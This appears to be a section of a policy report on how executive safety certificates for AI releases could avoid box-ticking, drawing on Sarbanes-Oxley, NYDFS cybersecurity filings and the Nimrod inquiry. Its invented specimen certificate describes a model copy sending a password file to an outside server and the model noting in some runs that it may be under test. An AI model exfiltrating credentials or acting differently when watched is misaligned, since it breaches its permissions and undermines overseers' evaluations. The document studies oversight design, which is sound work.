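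Calling a penalty civil may achieve less in Europe than in the United States. The European court looks at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the label in national law, so a large fine meant to punish and deter can count as criminal. The requirement that law be accessible is another reason not to base an offence on a privately sold standard, or on a secret test with no published description.

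## How certification turns into box-ticking, and how to tell

A clearly defined offence can stop an officer from lying about the facts on a form, but the officer can certify all of them truthfully without anyone at the company becoming more careful. Box-ticking means following compliance procedures without taking the care they are meant to ensure. Companies, auditors and judges can each behave fairly sensibly and still produce certificates from which outsiders learn very little.

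### How a requirement loses its substance

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), after Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't judge a surgeon's work, so the hospital produces written procedures, targets and minutes of reviews for the auditor to check instead. Staff may keep these records separate from their real work, so that a good audit is little evidence of good work, or they may start doing whatever makes the records look good. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because people take comfort from them even though it is hard to show what they achieved. When an organization with clean audits fails, people usually demand more audits.

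The same could happen at an AI developer. An auditor who can't judge a hacking evaluation can still confirm that the report exists, has the right headings and carries a signature. After a few years the company would have well-presented reports, but nobody outside it would know whether the tests were any good.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained how courts can make this worse. She mainly studied the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without spelling out what an employer had to do. In her account, compliance took shape in four steps:

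1. Employers could not tell what would satisfy the law, so they created visible signs of good faith, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these measures, sometimes by exaggerating the legal risk of going without them.
3. As more employers adopted the measures, people came to see them as what compliance meant.
4. Judges began to accept them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked.

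*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and several colleagues, examined about a thousand federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to the measures employers had adopted. By the end of that period, employers had largely written the standard that courts applied to them. Most disputes never reach a published decision, so the sample is not typical, but it covers the rulings that lawyers read when they advise employers.

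AI safety has already gone through much of this sequence. Developers wrote the first safety frameworks themselves, and California then required large developers to publish and follow them. No court has yet had to decide whether a framework, a safety committee and a signed certificate amount to reasonable care.

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec, examines rules that reduce a company's liability if it has an internal compliance program. A judge can easily see that a program exists but can hardly tell whether it works. A real program costs more than a cosmetic one and may uncover misconduct, yet both reduce liability by much the same amount. Krawiec found little evidence that these programs reduced misconduct, and pointed out that the lawyers and consultants who sell them benefit whether or not the programs work.

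The employers Edelman describes may be sincere, while those Krawiec describes are calculating, but an outsider would see the same paperwork from both. A drafter should therefore avoid giving companies legal protection just for a signature or for having controls. If the law gives any protection, the company should have to show that its controls caught something or that an outsider tried to defeat them and failed.

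### Weak controls that companies did not report

Managers sometimes leave a material weakness out of their section 404 reports, but how often is hard to measure because an unreported weakness is usually invisible. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) worked backwards from companies that later had to correct their accounts. They kept those whose errors came from control weaknesses that had existed at the time, and read what the companies had originally reported about their controls.

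Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness, and that share fell over time. The rest and their auditors had called the controls effective.

This makes a clean report less informative, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness, and no healthy company reports one by mistake. If 32 of the 100 report it, 968 companies publish clean reports, and 68 of those are wrong. A reader who sees a clean report can then lower their estimate of the chance of a weakness only from 10% to 7%. If 90 of the 100 had reported it, the estimate would fall to about 1%.

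The real figure may be higher than 32.4%, because the study covers only companies whose weaknesses led to errors that somebody found. Hindsight also makes a weakness look more obvious than it was. But Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report weaknesses if they needed outside capital or paid their auditors more for other work, and more likely to if they had recently changed managers or auditors. This suggests that some companies failed to report weaknesses because they had little wish to find or disclose them.

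In a follow-up study, Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined what happened to the companies afterwards. According to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015), it covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand. The American Accounting Association says penalties were more likely for companies that had reported their weaknesses than for those that hadn't, even among cases with evidence of deliberate misstatement. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they were unaware of it. The companies that reported may also have had worse problems, which would account for some of the difference. Still, a company's lawyer could read this study as a reason to disclose less.

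### Employers that decided the law did not apply

In July 2023, New York City began requiring employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and post the results. Later that year, for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found posted audits for 18 employers and the required notice to job seekers for 13.

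The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use identical software but have different duties because they give its scores different weight. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

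The audits that employers did post looked suspiciously good. They report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 0.8, and US regulators generally treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8. Yet *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to auditors, many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A poor result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which may cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

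In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 audits they could find and noticed how much the results depended on missing data. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, for a passing ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants do not state their sex, and none of them advance. If all 40 are women, the true ratio is 0.6, but the employer could post 0.84 without any false numbers in the audit.

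Enforcement did little to correct any of this. The law relies on complaints, but job seekers who see no notice may not know they have grounds for one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate.

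An AI certification law could fail in the same way if it lets developers decide which models count as "frontier" or which changes count as a "release". A company that decides the law doesn't apply to it should have to file that decision, with reasons, so somebody can challenge it.

### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had produced a "safety case" for the aircraft, a document meant to identify every serious hazard and explain how to control it.

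Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* sets out the sequence:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.
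- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.
- The ministry's team, which had not read them carefully either, later classified the fatal hazard as "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave added in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers who maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

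The ministry had a manufacturer's analysis, an independent adviser and several signatures, and the hazard was on the list. Nobody with the authority to sign had read far enough to object. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the military to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for reasons an aircraft might be dangerous instead of collecting reasons it was safe. An AI certificate could follow the same idea by having the officer state the best evidence against the company's conclusion before the conclusion itself.

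### A signature for software security

The US government has already tried something close to executive certification for software. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to buy software only from producers that attested to secure development practices. The standard form came out in March 2024. Earlier drafts required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. The final version from the Department of Homeland Security (2024) also let any employee with authority to bind the company sign.

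The budget office dropped the government-wide requirement on January 23, 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* that the policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The memo offers no data for this claim, and the form had been in use for less than two years. A critic replied in SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* that the form was cheap and had set a minimum level of security for anyone selling to the government.

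The memo also lets agencies keep using the form, which would be odd if it were worthless. The episode is therefore weak evidence that attestation failed. It better shows how easily a government can abandon a certificate when nobody has measured its effects. A legislature that creates a certificate for AI should decide in advance how to measure its effects, for example by counting the releases that companies delayed because an officer would not sign.

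### Auditors who sign without enough evidence

Outside auditors sign opinions too, and PCAOB inspectors check some of them afterwards. The most serious kind of finding means that the auditor did not have enough evidence when it signed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such findings at the four largest firms:

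| Inspection year | Audits without enough evidence |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Results elsewhere were much worse. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

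The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that inspectors focus on selected audits and risk areas, so deficiency rates may not represent a firm's work as a whole. Even so, until recently these firms signed about a quarter of the inspected opinions without enough support, despite having detailed standards, long training and a regulator that reads their files, all of which AI auditors will lack at first.

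The sudden improvement in 2025 has two possible explanations. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the regulator's staff credit better auditing. The blog suggests instead that inspections became more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and had the trend since 2022 continued, the deficiency rate would have been 17% instead of 8%. The blog acknowledges that this is speculation, because the inspection process is confidential. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, which would fit either explanation.

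A regulator of AI audits could make its inspection figures easier to interpret by having a second team repeat some inspections without knowing the first team's results. If the second team found many more faults, any improvement in the figures would probably be due to more lenient inspectors rather than better audits.

### Evidence that certification helps

Officers' certificates do seem to have led some companies to disclose problems. Ge and McVay (2005) studied 261 companies that disclosed material weaknesses after section 302 certification began in August 2002. They submitted their paper in November 2004, the month section 404 reports became compulsory, so these companies disclosed weaknesses before the law required a full assessment.

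One way of manipulating reported profits also became harder. Cohen, Dey and Lys, in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), found that managers' use of accounting estimates to flatter earnings grew until 2002 and then declined. But managers increasingly flattered earnings by other means, such as cutting useful spending to meet a target. The study compares the years before and after the act, so it can't separate the effect of the signatures from the effects of the Enron scandal, the collapse of Arthur Andersen or the arrival of a new audit regulator.

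Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) has a better design. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could postpone complying with section 404, so Iliev compared companies just above and below that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but they also bore substantial costs, and on balance the requirement lowered the market value of small companies. Officers in both groups signed section 302 certificates, so the comparison measures the effect of the controls assessment, not of the signature.

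The sworn statements that the SEC ordered in summer 2002 come closest to showing the effect of the signature alone, because the order changed little else. Studies of them conflict. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors hardly reacted to whether executives certified. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the share prices of large bank holding companies rose slightly when their chief executives certified. Banks are hard for outsiders to understand, so investors may have learned more from their executives' oaths. If so, investors might also learn something from the oaths of AI developers' executives.

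Better controls may also give executives better information. In *Internal Control and Management Guidance* (2009), Feng, Li and McVay found that companies with ineffective controls published less accurate earnings forecasts, which suggests that their managers were relying on faulty internal reports. This finding doesn't establish that making executives sign improves those reports. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed the research and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved since the act, but that the evidence that the act caused the improvement was weak.

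Together, the studies support assessing controls more strongly than requiring an executive's signature. A legislature that could adopt only one of these for AI should probably choose the assessment.

### Vague rules and over-precise ones

In Edelman's account, vague laws lead to box-ticking because companies fill in the unclear parts with whatever they find convenient. Many accountants blame precise rules instead. Enron could design deals around the 3% rule because the threshold was exact.

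Some experimental evidence supports the accountants. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked financial managers to decide how to report a lease, and those given a less precise standard were less likely to choose the flattering treatment. A manager who has only a general principle can't defend a choice by showing that it meets a numerical threshold. But in real life the principle restrains managers only if they expect someone to question their judgment.

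New York's law had a vague scope, which let employers opt out, and a precise formula, which let an employer publish a passing ratio that ignored applicants with missing data. The Nimrod safety case was box-ticking under a fairly open-ended duty to identify and control hazards, and section 404 leaves managers plenty of judgment over what counts as a material weakness. So neither vagueness nor precision can be the whole explanation. In all three cases, the person signing had little to gain from being candid, and nobody was likely to check whether a reassuring answer was true.

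An AI certificate could therefore add an open question to its precise factual statements, to cover what drafters can't foresee: "What result worries you most, and why did you release the model anyway?" The officer's answer shouldn't expose them to prison for a bad judgment, but a regulator should read it and be able to ask for more.

### Whether the threat of prison produces candor

No study cleanly separates the effect of criminal penalties from the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley, but it is possible to work out the incentives.

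An officer deciding whether to list a doubtful test result will list it if leaving it out is a crime and listing it carries no risk. But if listing it invites a lawsuit or an investigation, the officer will ask a lawyer whether the result has to go in, and the lawyer will look for a reading of the form under which it doesn't. The penalties imposed on companies that had reported their weaknesses suggest that the second situation is common. Companies can resort to lawyerly wording even when no one faces prison. One employer in New York posted its bias audit under a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

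Severe penalties can also produce too much disclosure. An officer who fears missing something may list 400 trivial exceptions, and the reader will overlook the one that matters. Haddon-Cave similarly complained that military safety cases gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones.

A law can encourage officers to be candid by treating them better when they disclose a problem than when they omit it. It could punish knowing omissions severely and bar prosecutors from using a listed exception as proof that the certificate was false. The company would still be liable for the underlying failure, since otherwise it could escape punishment for anything by disclosing it. The form could also require the officer to rank the exceptions and explain the five most serious in plain language.

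### Signs a reader can check

Identical wording from year to year is the easiest sign to look for, but it only matters in the parts that a company writes itself, such as its exceptions and its account of the evidence. Those should change when its models and tests do. The SEC prescribes the text of the section 302 certificate, so that should stay the same. If a developer has released three new models and only the dates have changed in its description of the evidence, somebody probably copied it. Readers need the old versions to check this. Gerchick and colleagues found New York audits that had replaced earlier ones at the same web address, so a law should require companies to keep every certificate online.

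A long run without exceptions is another warning. Suppose a developer has 40 safety controls, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing at least once in a year. The chance of a year with no failures is

0.95^40 ≈ 13%

and the chance of three such years in a row is about 0.2%. A company that reports three perfect years either has far more reliable controls than that or isn't finding its failures. At a failure rate of 0.5% per control, three clean years would have a chance of about 55%, so a reader should ask how the company looked for failures before accusing it of hiding them. Planting a few deliberate faults and counting how many the staff report would help to settle the matter.

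Readers can often compare dates to tell whether a company chose its tests after seeing the results. The test plan and its thresholds should predate the first run. A benchmark in the last two system cards that is missing from the new one needs an explanation, as does a new grading method that turns a fail into a pass. The same goes for interpretations, like the one OpenAI published alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics instead of only confirming the company's choices, which would make it harder for companies to choose tests after the fact.

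The most revealing check is to question the signer. A regulator, board member or journalist could ask which result came closest to stopping the release, who disagreed with it, and what would have made the officer refuse. An officer who did the work can answer in a few minutes without notes. One who names only the committee that approved the file, or the consultant who wrote it, probably signed much as the Nimrod's adviser did. Document logs can support this check by showing, for example, that the officer first opened a 200-page evaluation report four minutes before signing, too late to have formed a judgment from it.

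## A specimen certificate, and when the law should require one

A regulator can question a signer properly only if the certificate makes specific claims. The specimen below is for Plover 2, a model from an invented company called Larkfield AI. Larkfield skipped one test and got an unclear result from another, but its chief executive could still sign all seven clauses honestly.

### A certificate for one release

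> 1. Framework. On November 16, 2026, I decided to release Plover 2. Version 2.3 of our safety framework, in force since September 1, applied to that decision. Version 2.2 also required an outside laboratory to repeat the biology test. No laboratory did, so this release would not have met version 2.2.
> 2. Evaluations. The framework requires nine dangerous-capability tests before any release. We ran eight of them between October 19 and November 6. Annex A gives every result, including runs we discarded.
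> 3. Conditions and results. Testers had the tools that customers get, and our filters were off. In the hacking test, the model broke into 2 of 12 simulated networks, with five tries at each. Our threshold, set on October 1, was 5 networks. In the biology test, 9 of 20 novices completed the task with the model's help, and 5 of 20 did so without it. We could not rule out a dangerous level of help, so we turned on our biology filter on every platform on November 9. The other six results were below their thresholds.
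> 4. Exceptions. We did not run the ninth test, which measures how long the model can act without human direction, because the test servers failed. This breaks section 5.2 of the framework. We plan to run the test by December 18. Until then, our software stops every unattended task after two hours.
> 5. Incidents. On October 22 a copy of the model that our engineers were using sent a file of passwords to an outside server. We discovered this on October 26, changed the passwords, and told the state on October 30. Our incident log contains no other case of this model exceeding its permissions.
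> 6. Limits of the evidence. The biology test was too small to show whether the model gives a dangerous level of help. We did not test the model after further training, or in teams. In 7% of runs it mentioned that it might be in a test.
> 7. Inquiry. I read the eight test reports and the incident report. On November 12 I asked the heads of evaluations and security in writing whether they knew of evidence against any statement here. I attach their answers, and an objection from an evaluator who wanted us to wait for the ninth test. Nobody has refused to sign this certificate.

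The head of evaluations would sign too, for clauses 2, 3 and 6. The table shows two ways to get each clause wrong.

| Clause | Empty version | Overclaiming version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | We have a robust safety framework. | Our framework prevents catastrophic harm. |
| 2. Evaluations | We test our models extensively. | We ran every test that matters. |
| 3. Results | Test results informed our decision. | The model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. |
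| 4. Exceptions | We handle exceptions under our internal procedures. | We followed the framework in all material respects. |
| 5. Incidents | We take every incident seriously. | The model has never exceeded its permissions. |
| 6. Limits | No test is perfect. | The remaining uncertainty is insignificant. |
| 7. Inquiry | I reviewed such documents as I thought necessary. | I have personally verified every statement here. |

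Any developer could sign the empty versions, because almost nothing would make them false. The overclaim about incidents is plainly false, since the model sent out the passwords, but nobody could know whether the one about biological weapons is true. The overclaim in clause 4 may be the most tempting, because a lawyer could argue that the two-hour limit makes the missing test immaterial. If a jury found that reading reasonable, a prosecutor would struggle to prove the statement false.

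The biology result in clause 3 is inconclusive for a reason that a reader can check. The model's help raised the success rate from 25% to 45%, a gap of 20 percentage points. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of that gap is

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.147

so the 95% range is 20 points plus or minus 29, or from −9 to 49. Suppose Larkfield had decided beforehand that a gap of 25 points would be dangerous. The range then includes both no help at all and almost twice the dangerous level. If the gap stayed at 20 points, Larkfield would need about 670 people in each group to bring the top of the range down to 25. It is much easier to turn on the filter and certify that it is on.

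Clean records in clause 6 need similar care. By the rule of three, 200 different tasks without a leak would still be compatible with a leak rate as high as 1.5%.

Larkfield would have to collect much of this information anyway under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would make a developer publish each assessment of a new model's catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. It would also require a licensed verifier to file a new report within seven days of determining that something the developer told the government after an earlier assessment is no longer accurate. A certification law could put the same duty on the officer. If the December test showed that Plover 2 can act alone for days, Larkfield's chief executive would have a week to correct the certificate.

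Clause 4 is an admission that the company broke its own framework. If Larkfield is large enough to be covered by California's SB 53, that breach could cost it up to $1 million, so its lawyers would probably prefer the overclaiming version. Having to write the admission might also persuade the chief executive to wait for the test.

### New York's choice between certifying and admitting a failure

New York already gives executives a lawful way to sign when their company has fallen short. The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies, and its cybersecurity rules, known as Part 500, took effect in 2017. Section 500.17 requires a yearly filing. Since NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), companies must file one of two documents by April 15:

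- a certification that the company "materially complied" with the rules during the previous calendar year, based on records good enough to demonstrate it;
- an acknowledgment that it did not, which identifies every section it failed to meet, describes the failure, and gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that the company has made them.

The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years. Larkfield would probably have to file an acknowledgment under a rule like this, because one missing test out of nine looks material.

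The 2023 version requires more of the signer. The law firm Shipman & Goodwin reproduces an earlier form, in which the board or a senior officer certified compliance to the best of their knowledge after reviewing documents "as necessary". Under that wording, someone who had read almost nothing could have signed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Deadline Approaching* (2025), companies previously had to file a certificate, but neither the chief executive nor the security chief had to sign it.

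NYDFS has punished several companies for false certificates, and good faith did not protect them. EyeMed, a vision insurer, paid $4.5 million in October 2022 after an attack on its customers' data. Clifford Chance's *NYDFS Fines Health Insurer EyeMed $4.5 Million For Cybersecurity Violations* (2022) explains that the company had certified compliance for every year from 2017 to 2020 and maintained that it had done so in good faith. NYDFS called the certificates "improper" anyway, because EyeMed had not in fact complied. Other companies reached similar settlements:

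- National Securities paid $3 million. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, NYDFS maintained that its certificate for 2018 was false on the day the company filed it.
- First Unum and Paul Revere paid $1.8 million. They had certified compliance despite problems with a login control, including a configuration error. Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities* suggests that the regulator might have excused the error but would not tolerate a false certification.
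- Healthplex paid $2 million in August 2025. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* lists improper certificates for five years, as well as a report of a phishing attack that arrived months late.
- An insurance agency paid $1.9 million, partly for one improper certificate and two years in which it filed none, as National Law Review reports.

These penalties also covered the underlying security failures, so they don't show how much a false certificate costs by itself. In each case the company paid, not the person who signed. The certificates dated from before chief executives had to sign them, so the cases can't show whether that signature makes anyone more careful.

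NYDFS can also catch a false certificate without waiting for a company to report a breach. In a routine examination, it found that a mortgage bank's security chief had certified compliance although the bank had not done a comprehensive risk assessment, and that the bank had failed to report an incident that exposed private data (Jones Day, *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order*, 2021). An AI regulator should also examine companies routinely, so that it can find false certificates before a catastrophe happens.

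New York's system is less generous to companies that admit violations. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that an acknowledgment gives no protection from enforcement, so a candid company hands the regulator a signed list of its violations. NYDFS does consider good faith, cooperation and false information when it sets a penalty, but a company can't know in advance how much its candor will affect the penalty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked instead for protection from liability for companies that can demonstrate compliance, and NYDFS refused. An AI law could promise a fixed reduction, such as half the fine, for any breach that a company lists before anyone asks.

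The comparison with AI is limited because Part 500 contains requirements that the state wrote, such as yearly attempts to break into a company's systems from inside and outside. An AI developer certifying compliance with its own framework would have no such minimum. Larkfield dropped the outside biology test in September and could have dropped the ninth test too.

### Proposals for a Sarbanes-Oxley for AI

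The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (February 2026) proposes bringing the whole structure of the 2002 act to AI, with personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI companies work under the conditions that led to the accounting scandals: they know more than the public does, they have reasons to exaggerate, and they report on themselves without outside verification.

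It adds two rules with no equivalent in finance. Companies would have to disclose features that make their products seem human, because such features can lead users to trust the products too much. They also could not avoid responsibility by treating an AI system as a legal person. The second rule fits certification well, since the purpose of a signature is to identify a human who is accountable.

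The harms the preprint describes are mainly to chatbot users, and include suicides and hospital stays for psychosis. A certificate covering those harms would need different evidence from Larkfield's, such as how often a product fails to recognize a user in crisis. That might be easier to certify than catastrophic risk, because companies can observe and count such failures.

The parallel with finance explains why the public needs protection, but it doesn't show that a signature would provide it. Accounting standards define most of the terms in a financial certificate, whereas Larkfield's certificate has to supply its own tests, thresholds and conditions, and a reader still can't tell whether the thresholds were sensible.

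The main rival proposals rely on outsiders rather than the company's officers. Brundage and colleagues would build up third-party auditing. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, would require an independent audit, "not self-certification", before release and let a regulator block a model that fell short. Under that system Larkfield could not release Plover 2 until it had run the ninth test, whereas a certification law would let it release the model as long as it admitted what was missing.

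King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers. He compares a compliance check to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether the student answered the question, and a verifier's work to the professor judging whether the argument is sound. He expects verifiers to compete on quality, because no developer would want one with a reputation for incompetence. But some developers might want a lenient verifier.

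The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes that objection to verifiers whom developers choose and pay. It also describes a pilot in Connecticut, where a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification by one of them would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

Hassabis's plan for a standards body modeled on FINRA is another rival proposal. A Lawfare contributor had suggested a similar body in April 2026. The contributor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later helped develop a version that went to the White House for review.

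None of these proposals rules out a certificate. A verifier or auditor still needs a statement from the company to check, and a named officer gives them someone to hold responsible for it. But if a legislature had to choose between them, an independent check would probably be the better choice, because it would probably have caught more at Larkfield than a signature. An auditor could ask why the company had stopped using an outside laboratory, while the certificate only discloses that it had.

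### Whether signatures create standards or freeze them

Supporters of legislating now argue that a legal requirement would create the expertise needed to meet it. One benefit of the FRONTIER Act, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), is that it would create a market for independent verification, and with it a profession of engineers, evaluators, auditors and eventually insurers. The commentary is about verification rather than executive certification, but an executive who faces personal liability would also want to hire such people. The history of section 404 gives some support to the claim that a requirement creates expertise.

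New York's Part 500 is another example. It requires a risk assessment "sufficient to inform the design" of a company's cybersecurity program, which is rather vague. In August 2026 a small money transmitter called Order Express paid $250,000, partly because its assessment ignored threats specific to the company and didn't consider whether its existing controls were adequate. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) says other companies are unlikely to satisfy the regulator with a generic assessment. The order therefore made the rule clearer for everyone who has to certify compliance with it.

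That process is slow, however. The ransomware attack that led to the case happened in September 2022, almost four years before the order, and four years is a long time in AI. NYDFS could also draw on established practice in cybersecurity, and it can consider consistency with recognized frameworks such as NIST's when setting a penalty. An AI regulator would have less established practice to draw on.

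The argument against a legal requirement is that it can preserve a weak standard. King thinks writing today's technical standards into a statute would be a mistake, because criteria that suit current models will become misleading or stop applying. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) calls the current approach to developing AI standards harmful and proposes that dedicated boards take over.

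These are good reasons to keep test scores out of a statute, but they count less against Larkfield's certificate, which doesn't require any particular test. A certificate could still freeze weak standards indirectly. Once executives are liable for following their frameworks, their lawyers have a reason to keep the frameworks short and to resist adding tests that the company might fail to run. Larkfield would have had nothing to admit in clause 4 if its framework had required eight tests. The law could counter this by setting a minimum list of dangers to test for and having a public body review the list often.

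Requiring signatures might also make companies less candid. The study by Rice, Weber and Wu found that companies that had reported weak controls were more likely to face penalties later, which supports this concern. After the EyeMed order, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned of "significant complications" for companies that have to certify. If even an honest mistake makes a certificate improper, some executives will want to know less about their own systems, while others will file an acknowledgment every year to be safe. The 2023 amendment reduced this problem by requiring only material compliance.

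### When to require what

It makes sense for a legislature to wait for recognized standards before requiring a certificate of acceptable risk, because nobody can define acceptable risk yet. There is less reason to wait before requiring certificates of facts, such as whether a company ran a test, and waiting would not keep government out of release decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Factual certificates would at least give officials consistent information before they make such decisions.

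The law could also require process statements immediately. California already makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, so a new law would mainly need to add a named signer and a list of exceptions. This would be quick and cheap, but it would reward developers with undemanding frameworks.

Requiring developers to certify compliance or admit noncompliance, as New York does, seems better because the regulator learns about failures as well as successes. New York requires only a yearly filing, but an AI law should probably also require one for each major release, since a yearly report could arrive months after a dangerous model came out.

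New York also shows how to introduce such a law gradually. Companies had 30 days to adapt to the new filing rules, but the technical requirements took effect in stages. According to Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series*, the stages ran from November 2023 to November 2025, and the next filing was the first that had to cover every requirement. An AI law could start with the clauses on frameworks, exceptions, incidents and inquiry, which need no outside standard. Developers would report test results against their own thresholds at first, and against official ones once a recognized body had published them.

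The law also has to cover the right companies. King says the FRONTIER Act reserves its most demanding tier for developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion on AI and escape that tier because it sold nothing. He would extend the tier to developers that exceed either threshold. He also wants officials to be able to lower the bill's computing threshold, because more efficient training could produce equally dangerous models with less computing power. A certification law that borrowed the bill's definitions would need both changes.

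Criminal penalties should apply to only some breaches of the duty to certify, such as deliberate concealment. If Larkfield's chief executive had read the report about the passwords and then signed a certificate that left the incident out, a prosecutor would have a specific omission to prove. For honest mistakes, a civil fine on the company is enough, and it should be small if the company corrects the certificate promptly.

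The other suitable target is defying a specific order. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order must name the developer and the model, describe the source of the danger and the restrictions, and state what would lead the government to lift them. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 unless the government renews it on new findings. Suppose the government ordered Larkfield to keep its two-hour limit on unattended tasks, and an executive who had read the order told engineers to remove the limit. The prosecutor could compare the order with the software's settings and the executive's instructions, and the jury would not have to decide how dangerous Plover 2 was.
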